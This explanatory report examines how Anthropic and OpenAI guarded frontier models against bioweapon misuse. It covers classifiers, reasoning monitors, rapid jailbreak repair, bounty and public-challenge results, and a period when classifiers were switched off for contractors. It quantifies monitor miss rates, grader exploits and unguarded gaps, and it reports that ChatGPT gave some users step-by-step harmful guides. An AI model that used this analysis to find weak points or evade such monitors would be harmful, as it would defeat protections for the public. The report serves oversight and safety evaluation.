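A classifier that runs while a user waits has to be fast and use little computing power. Anthropic also used slower classifiers to check conversations afterward. These offline monitors could be more accurate, but they could not block an answer before the user saw it. Anthropic used them to estimate how often people got past the real-time guards, to find new jailbreaks and to measure false positives. Privacy and data retention rules limited what the monitors could check.

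Anthropic also relied on outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its bug bounty programme offered $1,500 to $26,000 to people who found and reported universal jailbreaks. It also paid outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially keys belonging to exempt organisations.

Offline monitoring was less useful than Anthropic had hoped, and by February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" it because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". This leaves Anthropic more dependent on people who report or advertise jailbreaks. Offline monitoring had the best chance of catching someone who found a jailbreak and used it quietly.

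Anthropic repaired the classifiers using a method from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers concentrate on repairing defences quickly because attackers often broke even strong ones within hours of release. When developers see a new jailbreak, they have a language model write many variations of it that ask for other harmful things. They then train the input classifier on these variations, so that it learns to recognise the general method as well as the original example.

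Peng and colleagues gave the defender one example of each of six types of jailbreak. After a classifier was retrained on these examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average. Adding up to 1,000 variations of each type to the training data reduced this to about 1.3 per cent. The defence worked less well against altered versions of the same jailbreaks, which an attacker would probably try next.

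Anthropic tried the same idea on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Splitting by date makes the test fairly realistic, since a developer also has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But the people who wrote the later attacks had never faced this classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

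The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions called GPQA-bio, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic believed that more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably reduce the problem. If they did not, repeated repairs could gradually make the model much less useful to biologists.

Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and testing it took another hour or two. Deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days of finding them, but thought a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

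Peng and colleagues wrote that quick repair works only if the developer notices the jailbreak in time, responds in time, and faces a threat in which no single failure does much harm. If one answer could lead directly to a disaster, repairing the classifier afterwards would be too late. This part of Anthropic's defence therefore depends on its assumption that an attacker needs help for weeks or months.

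### Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic listed seven ways someone might get substantial help from the model and explained why it considered each one unlikely or manageable. It did not argue that an attacker could never get past the safeguards.

| How an attacker might get help | Anthropic's answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Use a strong universal jailbreak that is publicly known | These will be rare, and Anthropic can find and repair them quickly |
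| 2. Find a strong universal jailbreak privately | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other testers |
| 3. Get a private jailbreak from someone else | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
| 4. Misuse an exemption, or steal an exempt user's access | Anthropic vets exempt users and monitors their use |
| 5. Steal the model's weights | Security controls make this very difficult for most attackers |
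| 6. Use a version that someone else made from stolen weights | The theft is difficult, and Anthropic would probably notice a widely available copy |
| 7. Ask questions that look harmless | The classifiers are meant to block these attempts too |

Anthropic considered the first route the most likely by far. When it wrote its policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for an AI model, and even a novice could copy one from the internet. The main purpose of the safeguards was to end this situation.

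Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards would work. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, even skilled people needed dozens of hours to find a universal jailbreak. The company also had evidence that a jailbreak could get past the safeguards without providing much help.

In one trial, Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search tools, another had a helpful-only model, and the last had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems.

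The result suggests that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warned that other jailbreaks might not have the same effect.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to explain why partial protection might be enough. They assumed that an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process and would otherwise get only partial information. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. They presented the model as an illustration because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. A real attacker could also retry after a poor answer or find the missing details elsewhere.

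### How often would a public jailbreak be available?

Anthropic's one forecast that people could later check was that strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days.

This depends on two quantities. Let D be the number of days that a jailbreak stays usable, and G the number of days between its repair and the appearance of the next one. The share of time during which a jailbreak is available is:

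D / (D + G)

If a jailbreak works for 5 days and the next one appears 45 days after its repair, the share is 5 / 50, or 10 per cent. This is one day in ten. For one day in five, the gap would need to be only 20 days. More generally, the gap has to be nine times as long as D for one day in ten and four times as long for one day in five:

| Days a jailbreak works | Gap needed for one day in five | Gap needed for one day in ten |
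|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 9 days |
| 5 | 20 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 40 days | 90 days |
| 30 | 120 days | 270 days |

The forecast is plausible if repairs take a few days. If they take a month, it is much harder to meet, because strong public jailbreaks could then appear no more than two or three times a year without breaking it. D also includes the time before Anthropic notices a jailbreak, so the company could build a new classifier in 40 minutes and still miss its forecast.

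Even if the forecast was right, it is less reassuring than it sounds. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and one day in five is 73. An attacker with months to spend could save difficult questions for those days, though they would have to switch to a new jailbreak each time and might get worse answers.

Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak against the classifiers since the launch, so by its own account it had easily met the forecast. Outside firms had not found any for sale in private spaces either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none were for sale or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

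Bounty hunters and outside testers had privately found jailbreaks, which "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". These did not count against the forecast because they never became public. If one had, the longer repair time would have made the forecast harder to meet.

### Short bursts and private jailbreaks

The argument is much weaker if a novice can benefit from brief help. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might use the model to write a detailed plan in a few days and then carry it out without further help. It left this possibility out of its main analysis because it thought an attacker with months available would benefit far more from repeated advice. In the February 2026 report, it said it still could not be confident about this.

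In Anthropic's own planning trial, participants wrote much better plans after two days with a version of Opus 4 that had no safeguards, which is some reason to worry about a jailbreak that works for five days. But those plans still contained critical mistakes, which people usually discover when they try to carry out a plan. They would then need more help, perhaps after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. It is therefore reasonable to assume that they would need to use the model for a long time, but there is little evidence for this.

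Private jailbreaks are another weakness, and the availability forecast does not include them. Anthropic argued that an attacker would have to find one well before everyone else who was looking. This is less convincing if different people find different jailbreaks, because a bounty hunter's discovery might not help Anthropic fix the attacker's. Anthropic later partly answered this objection by reporting that many of the jailbreaks it knew about used overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one could also stop others. But it also became less confident, calling the private-jailbreak route "unlikely" in May 2025 and "plausible" in February 2026.

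Finding a private jailbreak may also become easier. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses first, but a skilled enough attacker could build one too.

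### A gap in the coverage

The classifiers were also off for some users whom Anthropic had not chosen to exempt, contrary to the premise of all seven routes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on them. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August 2026.

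The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so nobody saw the problem through normal monitoring. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic later searched the conversations, and a model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. According to The Next Web, the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. In February 2026 it nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said that other unknown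 problems of this kind were now more likely.

Anthropic had written in its 2025 report that if the output classifiers stopped working and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat worse than having a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare, but for these contractors the classifiers were off for eleven months. The company had worked hard to estimate how often people would get past the safeguards but had not checked that they were on everywhere.

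### A standard that Anthropic interpreted itself

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires robust safeguards but does not specify how robust they must be. Anthropic chose what it called a "largely qualitative" interpretation, which required it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way.

Anthropic openly discussed stricter readings of its policy, under which it would have to guard against every route, including unlikely ones, or its safeguards would have to work every time. It rejected both because the policy also calls for measures to be proportional and to improve over time, and because the policy's rules on repair and monitoring assume that some defences will fail. Anthropic's reading is fair, since no classifier works every time and nobody has enough data on biological attacks to calculate the risk accurately.

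But "significant obstacles" is an easy standard to meet, because universal jailbreaks had been available to almost anyone and nearly any serious classifier would have made them significantly harder to find. The policy also asks for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that would greatly help them. Anthropic's own tests could support this only for the attacks that people had tried.

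The availability forecast could have been a firmer standard, because outsiders can understand what missing it would mean. Anthropic promised that if it learned of a change that seriously weakened its argument, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But it did not say which action a missed forecast would require. It listed stronger classifiers, extra layers of filtering and larger bounties as possible responses, and called them examples "rather than commitments".

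## How did OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 work?

OpenAI also used several layers of protection, but it put more weight than Anthropic did on finding and banning dangerous users. It trained ChatGPT agent to withhold dangerous biological details, had two other models check each conversation, and reviewed suspicious accounts. For GPT-5, it kept the same monitors but changed the safety training. It also had to deal with people who used GPT-5 through other companies' products.

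Parts of this system were running before July. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it had put early versions on o3 and other models it considered below the High threshold. It used them to improve the technology and fix problems in how staff reviewed cases. So o3 had some of the protection that critics thought it needed, although OpenAI's framework did not yet require the company to show that this protection was good enough.

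### Whom OpenAI planned for

OpenAI began with a threat model that described who might misuse ChatGPT agent, how they would do it and where the model would help them. It planned for the novices covered by the High threshold, and also for experts working with known threats, because the specialists it consulted were worried about those experts.

OpenAI's next threshold, Critical, covers help with designing a new threat. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security research, tested ChatGPT agent for this ability before OpenAI added safeguards. According to OpenAI, they found that it could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help in designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

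OpenAI then listed dozens of things an attacker might do along the way and looked for "critical" steps. A step was critical if an attacker who failed at it would be stopped or badly delayed, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI would be central to completing it. This let the company focus on the steps where withholding help would matter most, instead of blocking biology in general. But it kept the list private, so outsiders cannot check whether an attacker could bypass one of those steps.

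### Three kinds of biological content

The threat model led to a taxonomy, a set of categories that OpenAI used to train the model, to run the monitors and to pick out accounts for review. Its three main categories cover different kinds of answers:

| Category | What it covers | Response to the public | Response to vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help linked to biological weapons, with no likely legitimate use | Refuse | Refuse |
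| High-risk dual use | Meaningful help in designing, altering, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent | Stay general and leave out actionable detail | Answer in detail |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Answer | Answer |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category, because it includes work on vaccines and medicines. Answers to the same question can be low-risk or high-risk, depending on how much detail the model gives. In its June post, OpenAI said it wanted to support experts' understanding while leaving out the detail a novice would need.

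That approach protects better against novices than against experts. A general answer that is useful to a legitimate virologist is probably useful to a malicious one too. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might provide some high-risk content, because experts disagree about where some of the boundaries should be. OpenAI thought the model was more likely to refuse harmless questions.

The taxonomy also concentrates on biology, although OpenAI applied the High label to biology and chemistry together. The dual-use categories centre on living agents and laboratory biology, and the monitoring system first checks whether a conversation is about biology. The main safeguard against questions about chemical weapons would therefore be the model's ordinary refusal training, much as with Claude Opus 4.

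### Training and two monitors

As the first layer, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent itself to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. OpenAI then tested this training without the other layers, using two sets of prompts. One came from experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who had been trying to get forbidden answers. The other resembled real ChatGPT traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it to contain mainly dual-use and weaponisation requests.

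OpenAI backed up the training with two monitors. The first, a fast topic classifier, checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, the second monitor read it. This was a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It decided which category of the taxonomy an answer belonged to, and so whether the user could see it.

| Layer of ChatGPT agent | Material in the test | Result |
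|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from expert red-teamers | 0.879 answered safely |
| Model training | Filtered prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 answered safely |
| Topic classifier | Material representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to about 12 per cent of the expert prompts, compared with about 22 per cent for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that the company did not treat as High. The training had clearly improved, but the rate of unsafe answers was still far too high for training to be enough by itself.

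OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content. The classifier caught 96 of every 100 biology conversations, a recall of 96 per cent. For every 96 it caught, it also flagged about 34 that had nothing to do with biology, so about 74 per cent of its flags were correct, which is its precision. The false alarms did little harm because they only gave the reasoning monitor more conversations to check.

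Mistakes by the reasoning monitor mattered more. For every 100 harmful items in its test, the monitor caught about 84 and raised about 46 false alarms. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. The monitor would probably do better on more obvious cases. OpenAI did not publish the share of ordinary biology questions that the monitor wrongly blocked, which would have been a better measure of how much it hindered scientists.

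The monitoring system ran on all ChatGPT agent traffic and checked users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI warned that users might still briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the display of its work, even when the system then blocked the final answer. OpenAI did not expect this information to be detailed enough to do much harm.

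### Bans and referral to the police

In the last layer, automated systems scanned conversations for signs that someone was trying to create a biological threat, and human reviewers, including subject experts, looked at suspicious cases. OpenAI could ban the user's account, look for the same person returning under another account, and inform the police in extreme cases.

This layer relies on OpenAI's assumption that an attacker would need the model for weeks or months. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said that the company needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers had to catch misuse that automated detection missed before it led to harm.

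OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through the usual review process. Every red-teamer active in those two days ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned all of their accounts. The process worked from start to finish against people who were attacking the system intensively, but a user who asked a few careful questions a week would be harder to spot.

Later press reports suggest that OpenAI did not always ban users before ChatGPT gave them a harmful answer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, said that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI blocked most of the requests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*. But some users received step-by-step guides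 that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, which the law did not require. The summaries do not show which models gave the answers or how many of the answers concerned poisons, which the biology monitors might not have covered. They are therefore weak evidence about how well the monitors worked, but they suggest that OpenAI rarely referred cases to the police.

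### Trusted access

The restrictions would also hinder scientists who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was building a trusted access programme for these users. It planned to assess each organisation's security, biosafety controls and intended use of the model. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block weaponisation requests.

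This moves some of the risk to the approved organisations, since anyone who took over one of their accounts would gain access to a more helpful model. OpenAI considered the risk minimal because of its vetting, but in July 2025 it had no results to support that judgement because the programme was not yet running.

OpenAI later developed the idea into a separate product. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological and medical research that the company introduced in April 2026. Under a related scheme, OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use the model in work such as detecting outbreaks and preparing for pandemics, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

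### What could get through every layer?

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how often a harmful answer would reach the user. ChatGPT agent answered 0.879 of the expert red-teamers' prompts safely, so 0.121 got past its training. To stop one of these answers, the topic classifier has to recognise it as biology and the reasoning monitor then has to recognise it as harmful. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that both succeed is:

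0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804

The monitors would therefore miss about 0.196 of the harmful answers, and the share of prompts that got through everything would be:

0.121 × (1 − 0.804) = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent

On the filtered prompts that resembled real traffic, the same calculation gives 0.031 × 0.196, or about 0.6 per cent.

The two monitors together catch less than either would alone, because the reasoning monitor never reads what the topic classifier lets pass. If the reasoning monitor read everything, the first result would fall from 2.4 to about 2.0 per cent. OpenAI accepted this small loss to avoid running an expensive model on every conversation.

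These results are only an illustration, because the three figures come from three different sets of material and nobody knows how well the monitors would have done on the answers that the training failed to prevent. The published figures are consistent with the monitors catching all of those answers or none of them, so anywhere from zero to 12.1 per cent could get through.

The calculation also counts only one check by the monitors, but the real system checks several points in each exchange. If two checks were independent, the monitors would miss 0.196 × 0.196, or about 4 per cent, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of the prompts would get through. In practice the checks would not be independent, because wording that gets past a monitor once may well get past it again.

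An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 2.4 per cent per attempt, 29 independent attempts would give an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. But most of the failed attempts would be flagged, so the bans could stop the attacker before one succeeded.

The larger problem is that attackers choose their prompts, looking for ones that defeat the training and both monitors together. Once someone has a universal jailbreak that does this, the chance of success on the next question is no longer 2.4 per cent and may be close to 100. OpenAI recognised this and made preventing universal jailbreaks the main aim of its work. It also opened a bug bounty and set up a team to fix any jailbreaks that people found.

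Several layers of safeguards can also hide a failure in one of them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from a much later model. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with all their safeguards refused every time, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed that the model's own training had stopped working. OpenAI fixed the training after SecureBio reported the problem.

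### Safe completions in GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trained the model to handle doubtful requests. Earlier training mostly taught a model to judge the user's intention and then either answer fully or refuse. This could easily go wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 fully answered one request for technical information about setting off fireworks but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

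The new method focuses on the safety of the answer instead. In the first stage of training, OpenAI shows a model the safety policy and has it respond in one of three ways: answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something safer. OpenAI then trains GPT-5 on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it can apply the rules without seeing them.

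The second stage rewards the model for its answers. One grader scores how helpful an answer is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

The invented scores below show the effect on a dual-use question:

| Possible answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
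| General explanation with safe suggestions | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because OpenAI multiplied the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe answer. If it had added them, full instructions would still have earned 1.0. The formula also discourages blunt refusals, since a safe and useful answer earns much more.

OpenAI changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether a user seemed to be asking for advice or instructions to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. If a user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

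Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completions was as safe as the one with refusal training and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

The reasoning version of GPT-5 did better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, and its failures were milder. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7 per cent could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

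The controlled experiment isolates the effect of safe completions better than a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models also differ in design, training data and general ability. On biology, the experiment suggests that the method made the model more useful and its failures less severe, but did not make them less frequent. The gain in usefulness still matters, because researchers have less reason to want safeguards removed if the model answers their harmless questions. However, OpenAI ran the experiment on its own models, and another AI model did most of the grading. Human reviewers broadly agreed with the grader in a separate comparison, but that comparison covered illicit behaviour in general rather than biology.

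### How the safeguards did on GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI repeated the two tests of model training that it had used for ChatGPT agent:

| Model | Expert red-team prompts answered safely | Filtered prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

GPT-5's reasoning model did better than ChatGPT agent on the expert prompts and slightly worse on the filtered prompts. By the rough calculation above, about 1.5 per cent of its answers to the expert prompts and 0.8 per cent of its answers to the filtered prompts would be harmful.

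OpenAI did not retest the monitors for GPT-5 because they were the same ones used for ChatGPT agent. Their earlier scores should be a reasonable guide, but a monitor's performance also depends on the answers it checks. Safe completions lead the model to answer more dual-use questions in general terms, which could produce more cases near the line between low and high risk. Such cases were among those OpenAI had chosen as difficult for the monitor. A new test would have shown whether this was a problem.

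### Which versions of GPT-5 did the safeguards cover?

"GPT-5" was the name of a family of models, and OpenAI did not treat them all alike:

| Model | Where people used it | Treated as High? | Covered by the two monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT and the API | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | ChatGPT and the API | Not listed | Yes |
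| gpt-5-thinking-nano | API | Not listed | Not listed |
| gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini | ChatGPT | Not listed | Not listed |

The API, or application programming interface, lets other companies send questions to a model from their own software. The pro version is gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power, so OpenAI gave it the same classification. OpenAI also put the monitors on gpt-5-thinking-mini, which ChatGPT uses when someone reaches the usage limit for the larger reasoning model.

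All GPT-5 models had safe-completion training, and OpenAI had said in June that its frontier products already had some biological monitoring, so the fast main models had some protection. But OpenAI's formal argument about its High safeguards did not cover them. Leaving them out was consistent if they really were less capable, though it also meant that a user's protection could depend on which model the router picked. Independent testers later examined the smaller models.

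OpenAI may also have lowered GPT-5's risk rating within months. According to The Decoder's summary, it did so in the autumn of 2025, and executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often because this could block health researchers. The summary does not make clear which version of GPT-5 the change applied to, or whether OpenAI removed any safeguards as a result.

### API customers

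GPT-5 was the first model with High safeguards that OpenAI offered through its API. OpenAI can ban the account of a ChatGPT user who asks a dangerous question, but its API customers are app developers. A developer may have thousands of users and not know that one of them is asking about biological weapons, or the developer may be the attacker.

OpenAI used a "safety identifier", a code that an app's developer attaches to each request to show which user sent it. The developer can create the code by scrambling an email address or account name, so OpenAI doesn't need to learn who the person is. If a user seems dangerous, OpenAI can hold back answers until its monitor checks them, interrupt an answer partway through, or block that user without cutting off the whole app.

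According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A week is short compared with the months OpenAI thought an attacker would need, but it would leave time for a burst of questions.

OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, though it said it might cut off developers who refused to use them after repeated harmful requests. The identifiers also depend on developers' cooperation, because a blocked user could open a new account in the same app and get a new identifier. OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can look for returning users itself.

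OpenAI had other controls for the API. It could ask developers for identity or payment details before letting them use the reasoning models. Some business customers had agreements that prevented OpenAI from storing the model's answers. OpenAI still screened those answers for biological danger in real time, but it would have less of a record to review if it became suspicious later.

By June 2026, ChatGPT users could face similar delays. OpenAI said on a help page that month that many risky biology or cybersecurity requests from an account could trigger extra checks on everything the account asked OpenAI's newest models, including questions on other subjects. The checks stopped once the account's recent activity no longer looked risky.

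### How did this differ from Anthropic's design?

Anthropic and OpenAI both used separate models to check the main model's conversations, and both concentrated on biology. Anthropic's classifiers assessed whether an answer was dangerous as the main model produced it. OpenAI used a classifier that needed little computing to find conversations about biology, then a reasoning model to assess the danger. The reasoning model can take more of the context into account but needs more computing for each conversation.

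OpenAI was more cautious with trusted users than Anthropic was. It planned to keep blocking weaponisation requests from approved organisations, whereas Anthropic turned off its biological classifiers for exempt customers and relied on vetting and monitoring.

Anthropic forecast how often a strong public jailbreak would be available, while OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Later in the same document, however, OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch. Its claim sounds stronger than Anthropic's but is harder to check, because OpenAI didn't specify how many jailbreaks, or how many days with one available, would show the claim to be wrong.

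## What did the public challenge and the bounties find?

People found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers, but only after long searches, and the jailbreaks usually made the model's answers worse. OpenAI ran similar bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but no public account of the results has surfaced. So nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it concerns systems other than the one used with Claude Opus 4 at launch.

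### Two months with invited testers

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a classifier system it had not yet released. It ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues counted as active the 183 participants who sent at least 15 requests and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

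The testers received ten questions about CBRN weapons, which Anthropic had chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. They had to find a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. For each question, a language model listed the details that recurred in a helpful-only model's answers. A tester's answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

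Testers sent in 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five questions. The most successful tester reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

Anthropic's figure of "more than 3,000 hours" for this test reflects the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They adjusted the estimate using the testers' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

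Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, but one could still exist. If testers like these found one every 1,600 hours on average, they would still find none in a search of that length about one time in twenty. The prototype they tested also refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so the test showed that classifiers could stop skilled people for a long time, but not that they could do so while leaving the model useful.

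According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the classifiers, so many of the answers that passed were less useful than their scores suggest. One report appeared to pass on all ten questions because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifiers had worked. That is fair as a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have had the answers. In its later report on the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic recognised jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

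The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The results give him some support, as more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest. Partial success matters more for someone with training who is missing only a few answers than for the attacker Anthropic assumed, who needs help with every stage of a long project.

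### A week open to the public

Anthropic then let anyone attack a newer version of the classifiers, again guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants worked through eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic recorded more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four passed all eight, and they all did so on the last two days. Anthropic reviewed their methods and judged that only one, from a team of two, was a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline because its finder had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The remaining two did not qualify. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

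All four winners needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50. Anthropic presented these figures as evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but three of them had not found one that clearly qualified. The average also leaves out everyone who would have succeeded if the challenge had lasted longer, so a typical skilled person would probably need more than 50 hours. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can get it from whoever finds one fastest.

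The winners could not simply reuse a method that had worked on earlier questions. People who had already passed seven questions still needed at least three more hours of active work to pass the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. An attacker would have no grader and could test an answer only by asking an expert or trying to follow it, which would be slow and might be dangerous.

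The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question, though most people ran it again. Anthropic calculated that correcting these errors would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the last, so the errors probably did not prevent anyone else from winning.

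The public found one universal jailbreak and the invited testers in the earlier test found none, but this is weak evidence that the newer classifiers were easier to beat. If people found one every 3,700 hours on average, the invited testers would still have had more than a one in four chance of finding none.

### What the challenge could not show about Opus 4

These results do not transfer directly to Opus 4, whose classifiers were smaller, had a lower false-positive target, and guarded against biological rather than chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the deployed system would be as robust.

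The company also expected attackers to improve. In early 2025 few models had classifiers like these, so even experienced jailbreakers had little practice against them.

In some ways, the challenge was easier than a real attack. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so testers could keep working on the same weakness. With a released model, Anthropic could repair the classifiers and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The 50-hour average could therefore be too high or too low for Opus 4. It made more sense to test Opus 4 directly, and Anthropic began paying people to attack it on the day it launched.

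### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne that ended on 18 May 2025, four days before Claude Opus 4 launched. Testers attacked an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. On 22 May they moved to a new bounty on Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public sites if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats.

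In the safeguards report, Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour from the top reward of $26,000. But this counts only people who succeed. Dividing the prize money from the two earlier tests by all the hours people spent on them gives about $20 an hour for the first and $15 for the second. The bounty may attract an expert who is confident of winning, but for most people it would be a gamble.

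By the launch, Anthropic knew of several jailbreaks that could extract information it was worried about. It said that most produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would, and that it had effective fixes for the weaknesses they revealed.

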